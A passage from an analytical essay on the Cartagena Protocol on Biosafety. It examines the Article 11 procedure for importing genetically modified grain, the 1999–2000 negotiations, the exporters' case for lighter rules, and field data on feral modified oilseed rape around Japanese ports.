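The Parties have so far dealt with gene drives mainly through advice on risk assessment. In 2018 the parent Convention's members recognised that "research and analysis are needed" before anyone considers releasing organisms with gene drives, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2018). They also said that specific guidance might help with case-by-case assessments. The Protocol's Parties took up the question of guidance in a decision (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Risk assessment and risk management (Articles 15 and 16)*, 2022), and an expert group then drafted the guidance.

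The result was the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (2024). Its main example is the malaria mosquito. The expert group included Brinda Dass, who leads gene-drive policy at the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health in the United States, according to Global Issues' *Biodiversity Meet Suggests New Guidelines on Synthetic Biology Amid Persisting Questions* (2024).

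On 30 October 2024, in Cali, Colombia, the Parties welcomed the guidance and invited governments to use it. They also called for governments to consider related issues, including the traditional knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, when deciding on a release. In the same decision, they ordered training in risk assessment with a particular focus on gene drives.

Supporters of the technology were pleased. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) calls the outcomes a "turning point" and the guidance a valuable reference for national authorities. Critics had also wanted guidance, but because they doubted that authorities could assess these organisms reliably without it. Agreement was easier because the guidance is voluntary. A government can approve a gene-drive mosquito without following the guidance and still comply with the Protocol, as long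 as its assessment meets Article 15 and Annex III.

Parties found it harder to agree on whether to write more guidance. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, noted divergent views on LMO risk assessment when the Convention's scientific advisory body met in Panama City in October 2025. Third World Network argued there that methods designed mostly for land crops leave large gaps when applied to newer organisms, and that no Party should block voluntary help for others.

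The draft decision from that meeting, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025), puts most of the contested passages in brackets, the usual sign that governments have not agreed on the wording. One bracketed paragraph would have the Parties develop up to two more sets of voluntary guidance, with candidate topics including modified algae, fish and microorganisms, as well as organisms that carry genome-editing machinery to control pests. The text on a new expert group is also in brackets. The passage on gene drives, which is not bracketed, asks the Secretariat to keep collecting countries' experience of how useful the 2024 guidance is.

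The draft also invites governments to report on their use of Articles 13 and 14, and on whether risk data from one country can be used in another. Some wanted to add that a country must first confirm that foreign data are ecologically relevant to its conditions. For the maize, this would mean checking that butterfly studies from the exporter's fields are relevant to butterflies in the importing country.

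In Yerevan in October 2026, the Parties adopted a decision on the risk assessment of LMOs. The CBD Secretariat's announcement of 31 October lists the decision but does not describe its terms, so the 2025 draft shows what governments were negotiating but not what they agreed. Nothing in that draft, including the bracketed text, would have required a country to obtain its neighbours' consent before releasing a gene drive.

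## The Article 11 procedure for food, feed and processing

To sell its seed abroad, the company with the caterpillar-resistant maize deals with one importing government at a time. Each government receives a notification and decides whether to allow the import. Governments learn about grain of the same variety earlier, when a Party first approves the maize for domestic use. Suppose the exporting country approves the variety for commercial growing on 1 March 2027. Its government must inform all the other Parties through the Biosafety Clearing-House by 16 March, before the grain has a buyer and possibly before farmers have sown the crop.

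### The notice to all Parties

Article 11(1) requires notice when a Party makes a final decision on the domestic use of an LMO that "may be subject to transboundary movement" for food, feed or processing. Mackenzie and colleagues give as examples permission to grow modified maize, soya or oilseed rape commercially, or to market modified tomatoes. Export need only be possible, so a government must give notice of its decision on maize even if no grain trader has shown interest yet. Permission for field trials does not require notice.

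An importing country may also have to post a notice. The Biosafety Clearing-House's checklist for new Parties applies the fifteen-day limit to final decisions on importing commodity LMOs as well as on releasing them. If a country approves the maize for its feed mills, other governments can see its approval alongside the exporting country's.

The limit in Article 11(1) is fifteen days. Some secondary summaries give it as thirty, including *Key Elements of the Biosafety Protocol* from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology. Thirty days is the limit for announcing a changed import decision under Article 12, which does not apply to commodities.

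The negotiators knew that some governments could not rely on the internet. A Party without access to the Clearing-House can tell the Secretariat in advance, and approving governments must then send that Party each notice in writing. Mackenzie and colleagues presume that this also applies to countries with limited or unreliable access.

The text of Annex II published by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity lists eleven items for the notice. They include contact details for the applicant (presumably the seed company) and for the authority that made the decision. The notice must describe the modification, the technique used, the resulting traits, and the organisms that received and supplied the gene. It must also describe habitats where the organism could persist, although the grain is not meant for planting. Other items include the approved uses, a risk assessment report,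 and suggested methods for safe handling and disposal. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that the risk assessment may be incomplete for an importer, because it will normally cover conditions in the exporting country.

Much of this information also appears in a notification under advance informed agreement (AIA). But Annex II does not require a quantity, a shipping date or an importer's name, because the notice does not cover a particular shipment. An authority learns from the notice that the maize may enter world trade, but not whether any is on its way. The "may contain" statement in the shipping papers travels with the cargo, so it comes late for an authority that wants to assess the maize beforehand.

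The notice must also give the maize's unique identifier, if it has one. Mackenzie and colleagues compare this code to the ISBN of a book. The code refers to a particular modification, so if the company inserted the same toxin gene into two maize plants separately, the resulting lines would have different codes. A cross between two modified lines could carry both parents' codes or receive a new one. Officials can use the code to check whether the grain in a consignment is the maize in the notice.

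Under Article 11(2), the approving country must legally require the applicant to provide accurate information. Article 11 places no comparable duty on a trader who later ships the grain but did not apply for approval. Under Article 11(3), any Party may ask the approving authority for more information, but Article 11 does not expressly require a reply or set a deadline for one.

### What an importing country can do

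Once the notice is in the Clearing-House, neither the exporter nor the exporting government has to write to the importing country. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the onus is on the importing country to check the Clearing-House and, if it wishes, regulate the grain.

Article 11(4) lets an importing country make this decision under its own law. The country can require a notification, a risk assessment and written approval before the first cargo of maize arrives, much as the advance informed agreement (AIA) procedure would. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House, national rules often require similar steps. In such a country, a grain trader may face nearly the same steps as a seed company, though national law rather than the Protocol imposes them on the trader.

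The national law must be "consistent with the objective of this Protocol". Under AIA, a national procedure used in place of Article 10 must be consistent with the Protocol as a whole, which Mackenzie and colleagues think leaves less freedom. The negotiators debated both wordings for commodities in January 2000, according to the record kept by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. Because a commodity law has to be consistent only with the objective, it need not copy any particular step or time limit from the Protocol. A government could give itself 100 or 400 days to decide on the maize. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have less freedom than this, because its rules require them to run their approval systems without undue delay.

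Under Article 11(5), each Party must post its import laws for commodity LMOs on the Clearing-House, "if available". A trader can then look up the rules before signing a contract. But UNEP's training sheet *Timeframe for posting Information* shows no deadline for posting these laws, so a trader who finds nothing there cannot be sure that the country has no law. The Protocol also does not specify a language for the posted laws.

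Under Article 11(6), a developing country or one with an economy in transition that has no law of its own may declare through the Clearing-House that it will decide on a commodity LMO before the first import. It must make the decision within 270 days, based on a risk assessment under Annex III. The training sheet shows no deadline for this declaration either, so a country could presumably make one years after joining the Protocol. A rich country without a law cannot use Article 11(6), though it could more easily pass a law.

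It is unclear what counts as having no law. Most countries have general plant quarantine rules, and an exporter might argue that these rule out a declaration. Mackenzie and colleagues favour the view that a country may make one unless it has a comprehensive framework that covers commodity LMOs. This seems right, since quarantine rules mainly cover pests and diseases, and the officials who apply them may have no power to assess an added gene.

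A declaration also covers only LMOs "on which information has been provided under paragraph 1", meaning those for which a Party has posted a notice. This limit matters for grain from countries outside the Protocol. The United States, for example, is not a Party, so it has no duty to post a notice when it approves a maize variety. If no Party had approved the variety either, an exporter could argue that the declaration did not cover it. If the variety is widely traded, however, some importing Party may well have approved it and posted the information. A national law under Article 11(4) avoids the problem because it need not depend on notices.

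A country with neither a law nor a declaration receives only the notice. Article 11 then does not require a trader to wait for the country's decision, and the modified maize can arrive on the same terms as ordinary maize.

Countries that do decide may act with precaution, because Article 11(8) repeats the precaution clause of Article 10(6) for commodities. Mackenzie and colleagues report that negotiators argued at length over the wording for the advance informed agreement (AIA) procedure, then added it to Article 11 without further debate. Exporters won a separate procedure for grain, but that procedure is not based on an assumption that grain is harmless.

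### When the 270 days begin

Suppose the importing country has no law on commodity LMOs but has made a declaration under Article 11(6). On 1 June 2027, a grain trader applies to ship the maize to a feed mill there. The country has at most 270 days to decide, but Article 11 does not specify when that period starts.

If the 270 days start with the notice of 16 March, the country must decide by 11 December 2027. If they start with the trader's application, it has until 26 February 2028, the same date as for a seed notification that arrived on 1 June. The eleven-week difference falls after the northern harvest, when traders want to ship the crop.

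The drafting history supports counting the 270 days from the notice. In December 1999 Juan Mayr, who presided over the final negotiations, circulated a draft that counted them from the communication to the Clearing-House or to a country's national contact point. Article 11(6) also refers to the information in the notice.

But counting from the notice would be hard to apply, because the importing country would have to start assessing every commodity LMO that any Party approved, including many that nobody wanted to sell to it. If the trader first applied in January 2028, the deadline would have passed before anyone asked for a decision. Under the AIA procedure, the deadline in Article 10 of the Protocol runs from the receipt of a notification, and an application to import grain is the nearest equivalent. Since the final text omits the draft's starting point, a country can reasonably count from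 the application. It would do better to state the starting point in its declaration, where traders can see it.

Whichever date is right, Article 11(6) contains no power to extend the period. An authority assessing the maize seed under AIA can pause or extend its deadline, but one assessing the grain has no express power to do either. It might argue that a pause announced in advance keeps the timeframe "predictable", but that is hard to reconcile with the words "not exceeding two hundred and seventy days".

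Oddly, a country with an established biosafety law can choose its own timetable for decisions on grain, while a poorer country without one has a fixed time limit. Mackenzie and colleagues doubt that a country with no regulatory framework will find it easy to complete an Annex III assessment in that time. The country could refuse the import on precautionary grounds, but it would still need to carry out an assessment first.

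### What silence means

Suppose the trader has heard nothing by the end of 26 February 2028. For seed, Article 10(5) provides that the country's failure to communicate a decision "shall not imply its consent". For food, feed or processing, Article 11(7) provides that failure to communicate a decision under Article 11(6) "shall not imply its consent or refusal", unless the country specifies otherwise.

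ISAAA's summary mentions only that silence is not consent, leaving out that it is not refusal either. Mackenzie and colleagues think the negotiators added "or refusal" deliberately and that nobody can presume the words are redundant, but they find the practical effect unclear.

The trader could argue that the ship may sail because the importing country has not refused the maize and says it has no law on the subject. On this argument, keeping the maize out because the country has been silent would treat silence as a refusal, contrary to Article 11(7).

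A better answer for the importing country is that it declared it would decide "prior to the first import" and has not yet decided. The application is still pending, so the shipment can be held up without having been refused. The extra words still have a purpose on this reading, because the trader can keep asking for a decision and the government cannot claim to have completed the procedure by doing nothing.

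The negotiations also support the importing country. Under Mayr's draft, grain could go to any Party that had not reacted within 270 days. The Miami Group, an alliance of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay, was generally satisfied with the draft. The Like-Minded Group, which included most developing countries, objected to implicit consent, as did the Compromise Group, whose members included Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland. The issue was still open on 27 January 2000, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000), and the governments adopted the Protocol without the disputed rule less than two days later. Letting the trader ship after 270 days of silence would restore much of the rule they had removed. The words "or refusal" may have been a concession to the exporters in return, but that is a guess.

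The contrast may also affect seed. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that silence under Article 10 might count as an implied refusal, because only Article 11(7) mentions refusal. That is a lot to infer from two missing words, but it fits the purpose of AIA. The Protocol nowhere states outright that seed may not move without written consent. The European Union, however, forbids its own exporters to make a first shipment without the importing country's express written consent, in the part of its regulation headed *GMOs intended for deliberate release into the environment*. If the country has not decided after 270 days, the exporter must send it a written reminder.

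Article 11(7) lets an importing country specify what its failure to reply means, so its declaration could bar modified grain from entering without written approval. It could also let the grain in unless the government objects, although that would be risky for a government with few staff. Article 11(7) covers only decisions under a declaration. If a country has its own import law, that law determines what happens when officials do not reply.

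### A risk assessment written for sowing

Countries that rely on a declaration must follow Annex III. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that its guidance addresses organisms intended for release into the environment. When assessing maize seed, an assessor who follows it asks what will happen when farmers plant whole fields of it. For feed grain, the assessor first needs to know how many viable kernels would escape from lorries and storage yards, and whether plants growing from them would survive. The toxin's safety for animals that eat the maize also matters more for feed grain than for seed.

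Annex III is mainly about environmental risk. It also covers human health, but offers little help with food and feed safety. For that, Mackenzie and colleagues suggest drawing on the Codex Alimentarius, which sets international food standards. Annex III allows the information required to vary with the organism's intended use, so an assessor can ask about spillage and leave out the effects of large-scale planting. An inexperienced authority would have to work out much of this for itself.

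Paying for the risk assessment is another difficulty. For seed, Article 15 lets the importing country make the notifier pay. Article 11 has no notifier and does not mention costs. A country could try to charge the grain trader through its Article 11(6) declaration, but without a law behind it, the charge might not survive a challenge in the country's own courts. The countries that most need Article 11(6) may therefore have to pay for the assessment themselves.

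Article 11(9) partly addresses this. A Party may indicate that it needs money, technical help or training to deal with commodity LMOs, and the Parties must cooperate to meet those needs. The paragraph does not specify where the country should apply. Mackenzie and colleagues infer that countries would make requests through meetings of the Parties and the treaty's financial mechanism, as well as directly to other governments. There is also a roster of experts to help authorities with decisions, but the Protocol provides for such help under Article 10, which strictly does not cover grain. Mackenzie and colleagues still expect countries to need similar help with commodities.

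### In what sense Article 11 is lighter

The table compares the two procedures as the Protocol sets them out. National law can make the treatment of grain much stricter.

| | AIA, for LMOs meant for release | Article 11, for commodity LMOs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The first intentional shipment to a country | A Party's final decision on domestic use of an LMO that may be exported |
| Who informs whom | The exporting government or the exporter notifies the importing country | The approving government informs all Parties through the Clearing-House |
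| Who must act first to bring an import under control | The exporting side, by sending a notification | The importing country, by passing a law or making a declaration |
| Deadline | 270 days from receipt of the notification, with pauses and extensions | Fifteen days for the notice; the import decision follows national law or, under a declaration, takes at most 270 days from an unstated start |
| Effect of silence | Not consent | Under a declaration, neither consent nor refusal unless the country specifies otherwise; elsewhere, national law decides |
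| Precaution | Allowed under Article 10(6) | Allowed under Article 11(8), in nearly identical words |
| Review | The importing country may change its decision on new evidence; the exporting side may request a review | No procedure in the Protocol; national law decides |

Article 11 requires less of the exporting side than AIA does. A company that wants to sell its maize seed in forty countries may need forty notifications, while a single notice on the Clearing-House covers the grain for every Party. ISAAA describes the purpose of Article 11 as early warning in place of "shipment-by-shipment approvals". The phrase overstates what AIA requires, since AIA covers only the first shipment of an organism to a country. But even one notification per country would be a burden for traders who mix and resell their cargoes.

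An importing government still has to watch the register, decide which organisms concern it, and write a law or at least a declaration. The negotiators assigned this work to importers deliberately. In *Commodities*, the Swiss negotiator François Pythoud describes a belief at the talks that the importer should apply any measure on such goods. Pythoud also stresses information and training, without which many importers could not do this work.

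Exporters gave up some certainty in exchange. A country that refuses maize seed under AIA must give its reasons and respond to a request for review within ninety days. Article 11 imposes neither duty, so a trader whose grain is refused has to rely on the importing country's own law or persuade a government to complain at the WTO. Each importing country could also have its own procedure for the same maize.

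The importing country's right to refuse is as strong for grain as for seed. It can require prior approval for either and refuse when the science is uncertain. The two procedures differ most when a government has done nothing to prepare. If it ignores a notification about maize seed, the exporter still has no consent to ship, but the same maize can arrive as grain without anyone asking for permission if the government has never passed a law or made a declaration about grain.

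## The argument for treating commodities separately

Grain-exporting countries argued in the negotiations that a treaty should require prior consent for seed but not for food and feed, and the lighter procedure for grain follows from that position. Most other governments resisted, and the disagreement was one reason the talks collapsed in February 1999.

### From Cartagena to Montreal

Negotiations began in 1996, but the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity writes that delegates did not discuss commodities in detail until the Cartagena session. The draft they started from had more than 670 square brackets around disputed wording, according to the Convention's *Report of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000).

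Veit Koester, who chaired the working group, proposed his own text to break the deadlock. The revised version kept commodities out of AIA but let governments require a similar procedure under domestic law. More than fifty countries expressed reservations about the text, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–23 February 1999* (1999).

The Miami Group of grain exporters was content with Koester's treatment of commodities and asked in its written submission that the articles on AIA stay unchanged. But it wanted the rules on shipping documents to cover only organisms under AIA, which would have left grain without any special papers. It also wanted to delete the clause that let importers act on incomplete science.

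The Like-Minded Group of developing countries wanted AIA to apply before the first shipment of every LMO, with importing countries free to waive it for organisms "destined exclusively for food, feed or for processing". In exchange for this wording, the group offered concessions on ten other issues, including an article on liability and the coverage of processed products, but it did not get agreement.

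The European Union proposed to keep Koester's exclusion and have the Parties decide at their first meeting how AIA should apply to commodities. It also wanted shipping papers to identify modified grain. As a concession to the exporters, it offered to drop the clause on incomplete science.

| Proposal in February 1999 | First import of modified grain | If the importing government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
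| Koester's revised draft, which the Miami Group accepted on this point | No AIA, though domestic law may require something similar | The treaty does not hold up the grain |
| Like-Minded Group | AIA, unless the importing country waives it | The exporter has no consent to ship |
| European Union | As in Koester's draft, until the Parties decide how AIA applies | Depends on what the Parties decide |

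A government could have required prior approval for grain even under Koester's draft, or let grain in freely even under the Like-Minded Group's. The two proposals differed in their default, which matters most for governments that never choose.

The Like-Minded Group, the Central and Eastern European countries and the Compromise Group all supported the EU's package. The Miami Group refused it, and the meeting broke up at about 5 a.m. on 24 February. Farmers Weekly's *Global GMO talks fail* (1999) reported that the exporters objected on free-trade grounds even though the draft left out agricultural commodities. The EU's extra clause may help explain the refusal, since exporters would have been joining a treaty before they knew whether their grain would need consent.

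Pomerance (2013), who oversaw US policy in the talks through the Cartagena meeting, writes that failure was better than accepting a final proposal that would have restricted trade through "unworkable procedures". The Like-Minded Group's lead negotiator, Tewolde Egziabher of Ethiopia, blamed the exporters. "All agreed, all compromised, but for one small group of countries," he said at the close, according to GRAIN's *Trade rush supersedes biosafety*. Egziabher later claimed in *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations* that the Miami Group wanted no regulation of these organisms at all. That is an exaggeration, since the group accepted AIA for seed.

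At informal talks in Vienna in September 1999, the Compromise Group suggested resolving the dispute by writing a separate procedure for commodities into the treaty. Every group agreed to consider the idea, though the Like-Minded Group insisted that the new procedure be as robust as AIA. In December Juan Mayr, the Colombian minister presiding over the talks, turned the idea into draft text. His draft gave countries 90 days from the notice of a new variety to declare that they would regulate it, but the final Article 11 sets no such deadline.

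Cullet, in *The Biosafety Protocol*, thinks the breakdown of world trade talks in Seattle in late 1999 helped the Montreal talks in January 2000, because negotiators arrived more conciliatory. They still disagreed about shipping papers on the last night. According to Third World Network, the Like-Minded Group was the last to accept the weak statement that a cargo "may contain" LMOs, and did so because there would otherwise have been no Protocol. Mayr read the amendment aloud, and governments adopted the treaty at 4:50 a.m. on 29 January.

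The United States and the EU both welcomed the final text. Loy (2000), the head of the American delegation, called it "a major improvement" on the Cartagena draft in *Press Statement Upon Adoption of the Biosafety Protocol*. The European Commission claimed in its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signature* (2000) that the EU had achieved all its main objectives. Both had some reason to be pleased, because the exporters had kept grain out of the advance informed agreement (AIA) procedure and the Europeans had kept the clause on incomplete science, which now applied to grain as well.

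### The exporters' case as premises

The exporters' case can be pieced together from their delegates' arguments and from official statements. Fuller (2000), in *Negotiators Meet in Montreal to Finalize Biosafety Protocol*, quotes David Sandalow, a senior US official at the talks, on much of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Protocol protects biodiversity, and an organism threatens biodiversity only by getting into the environment.
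2. Grain meant for eating or milling does not get into the environment.
3. Prior consent for bulk grain would cause prohibitive delay and cost.
4. Importing countries can protect themselves through national law.
5. Therefore the treaty should require prior consent for seed but not for grain.

If premises 1 and 2 were strictly true, the exporters would hardly need the other two, because requiring consent for grain would protect nothing and even a small cost would be too much. Premises 3 and 4 matter once someone admits that a little grain escapes. The exporters can then argue that the small risk is outweighed by the large cost of requiring consent, and that a country that disagrees has another remedy.

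### Biodiversity and human health

Sandalow told Fuller that the parent Convention was an environmental agreement and should not become one on food safety or trade. Other developed countries made the same point in Cartagena, adding that specialised bodies already dealt with health. Developing countries replied that health and biodiversity were inseparable and that protecting health should be a primary aim.

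The compromise was to add the phrase "taking also into account risks to human health" wherever the text mentions harm to biodiversity. Article 2 also encourages Parties to consider the work of international bodies that deal with health. After the treaty was adopted, the U.S. Department of State's *Biosafety Protocol* still described it as an environmental agreement that "does not address food safety".

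If that description means that health is irrelevant, it is hard to reconcile with the text. Article 11(8), the precaution clause for commodities, uses the same phrase about health, so governments evidently expected importers to consider health when they decided on grain. And if health counts for its own sake, the Protocol's two procedures seem almost the reverse of what they should be, because seed is treated more strictly than grain even though far more people eat maize than sow it.

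The exporters reasonably reply that the treaty would be an odd way to regulate food safety. If the maize's added toxin were harmful to eat, it could be just as harmful in flour, which the Protocol hardly covers. A government worried about what its people eat needs a food law that applies to both the grain and the flour. The Protocol's focus on living organisms makes sense mainly because they can spread.

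Premise 1 describes the treaty's aim too narrowly, but health alone is a weak reason for putting grain under AIA. The objection is stronger in a country with no working food law, where consent at the border might be the only check. In that case the disagreement is about premise 4.

### Grain that escapes or is sown

In Cartagena, many developing countries argued that any LMO, whatever its intended use, could escape during transfer and handling or be planted. Several developed countries replied that LMOs meant for food or feed posed no significant threat to biodiversity. Multinational Monitor (1999), a magazine critical of the American position, reported that the Miami Group went further and claimed that food and feed have no environmental impact.

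These replies differ. One is that no grain escapes, another that little does, and a third that the escaped plants do no harm. Sandalow said that commodities "are not designed to be introduced into the environment". That is true, but it describes their purpose rather than where the grain ends up.

A hypothetical shipment illustrates why both sides could feel sure of themselves. A maize kernel weighs about 0.3 grams, so a cargo of 30,000 tonnes holds about 100 billion kernels. If one kernel in a million escaped and grew into a plant, the exporter could point out that 99.9999% of the kernels went where they were supposed to go. But the importing country would still have 100,000 modified maize plants, enough to plant a little over one hectare of farmland, growing untended along roads and around storage yards.

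Whether those plants matter depends on the crop and the place. Maize rarely survives long without cultivation, but it may cross with traditional varieties growing nearby. Oilseed rape survives much better without cultivation. Field surveys are needed to measure how much imported grain escapes or ends up in fields. Premise 2 therefore has to become something like "grain usually gets into the environment much less than seed does".

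The weaker premise supports a lighter procedure for grain on average, but it gives less support for one when nobody in the importing country has assessed the particular variety. This was roughly the Like-Minded Group's position. Under its proposal, a government could examine the maize, decide that spilled grain would die out, and waive the procedure. Koester's draft wrote that judgment into the treaty for every crop in every country, and a government that disagreed had to legislate. The co-chairs of one negotiating group tried to persuade delegates that the two uses might carry different levels of risk, but many developing countries rejected even that. Their objection was weak, since nearly all of a seed shipment ends up in the soil.

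### What prior consent would cost

Sandalow's practical objection was that maize from different places ends up in the same hold, because ships may call at many ports, unloading some grain and taking on more. He argued that AIA for such cargoes would mean keeping shipments apart and tracing grain back to the field. He said this would take "massive new investments in infrastructure", though Fuller's report gives no estimate of their size.

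The burden on trade depends heavily on whether a government must approve each cargo or each variety. The grain trade could not work if every cargo needed its own approval and each approval could take 270 days. But if each variety needed approval only once, an exporter might wait 270 days to ship the first cargo and then ship freely for years.

The fear that each cargo would need consent had some basis, because in 1997 most developing countries wanted AIA to cover later shipments as well as the first. But delegates agreed on 17 February 1999 that it would apply only to the first, and the Like-Minded Group's proposal a week later reflected this. After the treaty was adopted, the U.S. Department of State still stressed that it did not require "transaction-by-transaction" consent for commodities, although no major group had asked for such consent for almost a year.

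An American delegate quoted by Multinational Monitor gave a better reason for the worry, that because crops are mixed in transport, a rule about varieties becomes a rule about every shipment. Suppose a ship loads maize from 500 farms, and one farm in a hundred grows a new variety that the importing country has not approved. If the farms are a random sample, the chance that the cargo contains none of the new maize is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so one missing approval would affect almost every ship.

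An exporting country in this position has few good options. The seed company can hold back the new variety at home until the main foreign customers have approved it, but the country's farmers lose the benefit in the meantime. Grain handlers can try to keep the new maize separate, or they can ship the mixture and risk having it rejected. The problem would mostly go away if importing countries tolerated small traces of varieties that another government had already assessed, but AIA sets no threshold for such traces.

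A late import approval can lead to large claims, as the best-known case shows. In 2011 the seed company Syngenta began selling American farmers a modified maize called Viptera, which China had not approved for import. Chinese inspectors started turning away cargoes containing it in late 2013, and China approved it in December 2014. American farmers and grain businesses claimed that the loss of the Chinese market had pushed down prices, and Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle.

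The $1.5 billion settlement is a poor measure of economic cost because it reflects what the parties feared from a trial. Lower maize prices also helped American livestock farmers who bought feed, and the record US maize harvest in 2013 would have lowered prices anyway. Still, the size of the settlement suggests that the problem was not trivial.

China was applying its own import rules, however, and the United States is not a Party to the Protocol. The losses occurred under the arrangement the exporters had wanted, in which grain stays outside AIA and each country decides under national law. Applying AIA to grain would have increased the number of countries whose missing approval could cause such losses, but exempting it did not prevent them.

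Governments never adopted AIA for grain, so the workload it would have created can only be inferred roughly from national approvals. The opinion article *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, by Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, is very critical of the Protocol. It cites 4,485 risk assessments of modified crops between 1994 and the end of 2019, by 29 countries that grow such crops and 69 that import them. That is about 45 to 65 assessments per country in 26 years, or roughly two a year, depending on how many countries are in both groups.

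Two assessments a year does not sound prohibitive for a government with a functioning authority, though the number varies widely between countries and the average includes assessments for growing crops as well as for importing them. The average also does not measure how long each decision took, which matters to a trader with a ship to load.

Ludlow and colleagues believe that the Protocol has been one of the biggest barriers to innovation in crop biotechnology. Their main comparison covers 55 countries as of 2019. Of the 49 that were Parties, 19 had adopted modified crops (39%), against five of the six that were not (83%). They acknowledge that this does not prove causation. An obvious alternative explanation is that big growers such as the United States, Canada and Argentina already had commercial reasons to stay out of the treaty. Because the comparison covers only which countries adopt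 modified crops, it also cannot show what it would cost to ask for consent before importing grain.

The cost of testing and labelling is separate from the cost of consent. A government could approve a variety once and then let in every cargo without testing. Tests become necessary when some varieties in the trade remain unapproved, or when shipping papers must list what is in the hold. Article 18 of the Protocol covers those papers, and the "may contain" statement that governments agreed on in Montreal requires no test. The EU's 1999 proposal was stricter, but even that asked for a list of relevant varieties from among those approved in the exporting country, which a trader might have compiled without sampling the cargo. An estimate of the cost of sampling and testing each cargo is therefore an estimate for a strict documentation rule, and is little evidence for or against premise 3.

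So premise 3 is right about requiring consent for every cargo, but that idea was no longer under negotiation when the talks collapsed. The exporters had a real but narrower complaint about requiring consent for each variety. Countries approve the same crop at different times, and bulk traders cannot easily keep approved grain separate from the rest.

### National law as the alternative

The State Department pointed out in 2000 that countries could require approval of new crop varieties under their own laws, "as many currently do". The EU was one of them. But many of the countries most worried about modified grain had no such law.

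The negotiators knew that some countries had no regulatory system. In Montreal, François Pythoud, who chaired the group on commodities, reported long discussions about what to do for them. Some delegates wanted a procedure in the treaty, while others preferred to emphasise training and cooperation between exporting and importing countries. Article 11 ended up with both, through the declaration that a developing country can make under Article 11(6) and the promise of help in Article 11(9). The preamble also recognises the "limited capabilities of many countries" to cope with the risks.

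A government that cannot write an import law will probably also struggle to assess a notification, so an exporter might argue that AIA would not have helped it much. This is a fair point about the quality of the decision, but AIA gives some protection even to a government that never makes a decision.

For grain, though, that protection could be dangerous. A year's delay to a seed shipment costs a company some sales, but a country that depends on imported maize could run short of food or feed because its government had not replied to a notification. The Like-Minded Group's waiver would have prevented this only if the government remembered to use it. The choice of default depends on whether a government's failure to act would do more harm by letting in an unassessed cargo or by keeping out a needed one. For a poor country that imports much of its food, letting in the unassessed cargo is not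 obviously worse.

An importing country that relies on national law alone is also more exposed to trade disputes. Multinational Monitor observed in 1999 that a treaty would help countries with strict rules to resist challenges at the WTO. A government that refuses grain because a treaty requires its consent has a somewhat stronger defence than one acting on its own initiative. Such a challenge succeeded in 2006, when the WTO's dispute body ruled that the EU's 1999 to 2003 moratorium on modified products was illegal because it caused undue delay, as Ludlow and colleagues recount. Article 11(4) gives importers some support by confirming their right to decide.

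Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension. If every importing country protected itself as premise 4 suggests, by requiring approval before the first cargo of each new variety, exporters would face much the same delays described as prohibitive in premise 3. The delays might be worse, since each country could set its own forms and deadlines.

The exporters could answer that national rules are more flexible. A country can tolerate traces, accept another government's risk assessment, or decide that a crop with no wild relatives nearby needs no approval. Many countries will reasonably conclude that they do not need a consent procedure for grain. That is a good reason to leave the decision to importers, but a weaker one for letting grain in by default where no government has decided.

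## Whether imported grain stays out of the environment

Exporters claim that commodity grain does not get into the environment. This claim is easiest to test in countries that import a modified crop but do not grow it commercially. A modified plant beside a road there probably grew from imported goods, and a test on one leaf can identify it.

Arguments about such plants often fail to distinguish four events. First, grain spills from a ship or lorry. Second, some of the spilled seeds germinate. Third, the plants set seed and keep a population going without new spills. Fourth, the population harms biodiversity, for example by crowding out native plants or passing the added gene to a wild relative. A count of roadside plants in a single spring shows that grain has spilled and germinated, but not that the population can sustain itself or that it harms biodiversity.

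Finding a similar number of patches of plants every year does not show that a population sustains itself, because new spills may be replacing the patches that die out. If spills start 50 new patches a year and each patch survives for two years on average, surveyors will find about 100 patches every year, even if hardly any of them lasts a decade. To show that a population sustains itself, researchers have to follow individual patches or find a population where the spills have stopped.

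### Oilseed rape around Japanese ports

Japan has the longest record on this question. It imports more than two million tonnes of oilseed rape (canola) a year, mostly from Canada, and crushes it for oil. Most Canadian oilseed rape carries an added gene that lets it survive either the weedkiller glyphosate or the weedkiller glufosinate. Nobody grows these varieties commercially in Japan.

Each spring from 2006 to 2011, researchers searched within five kilometres of 12 ports that unload the seed. They treated plants more than ten metres apart as separate groups, so a group could be a single plant. The six yearly counts totalled 1,029 groups, of which 414 (40%) included at least one modified plant. Modified plants grew around ten of the 12 ports, so imported seed almost certainly spills and germinates.

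Import volume poorly predicted where the plants grew. Kobe unloaded more than 420,000 tonnes a year and had 46 groups of plants in total, while Hakata unloaded less than 140,000 tonnes a year and had 232, nearly 19 times as many per tonne. The method of transport, the amount of bare soil near the docks and the frequency of weeding probably explain much of the difference. The number of groups with modified plants rose significantly at Hakata, but the ports showed no common trend.

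Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies (NIES) has monitored oilseed rape along two main roads on foot. Along 20 kilometres of Route 51, it counted 2,162 plants in 2005 and 25 in 2014. It found no modified plants there in 2011 or 2012 and one in 2014. Along 10 kilometres of Route 23, near the port of Yokkaichi, more than 70% of the plants were modified in every year from 2010 to 2020, although the total number of plants tended to fall.

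The decline along Route 51 does not prove that escaped oilseed rape dies out if left alone. *A Review of the Unintentional Release of Feral Genetically Modified Rapeseed* (Sohn, Pandian and colleagues, 2021) reports that the count rose to 4,066 in 2006 and then fell to 278 in 2007, apparently because of roadworks. Modified plants were also scarce from the start. Only 35 of the plants found in 2005 tolerated either weedkiller.

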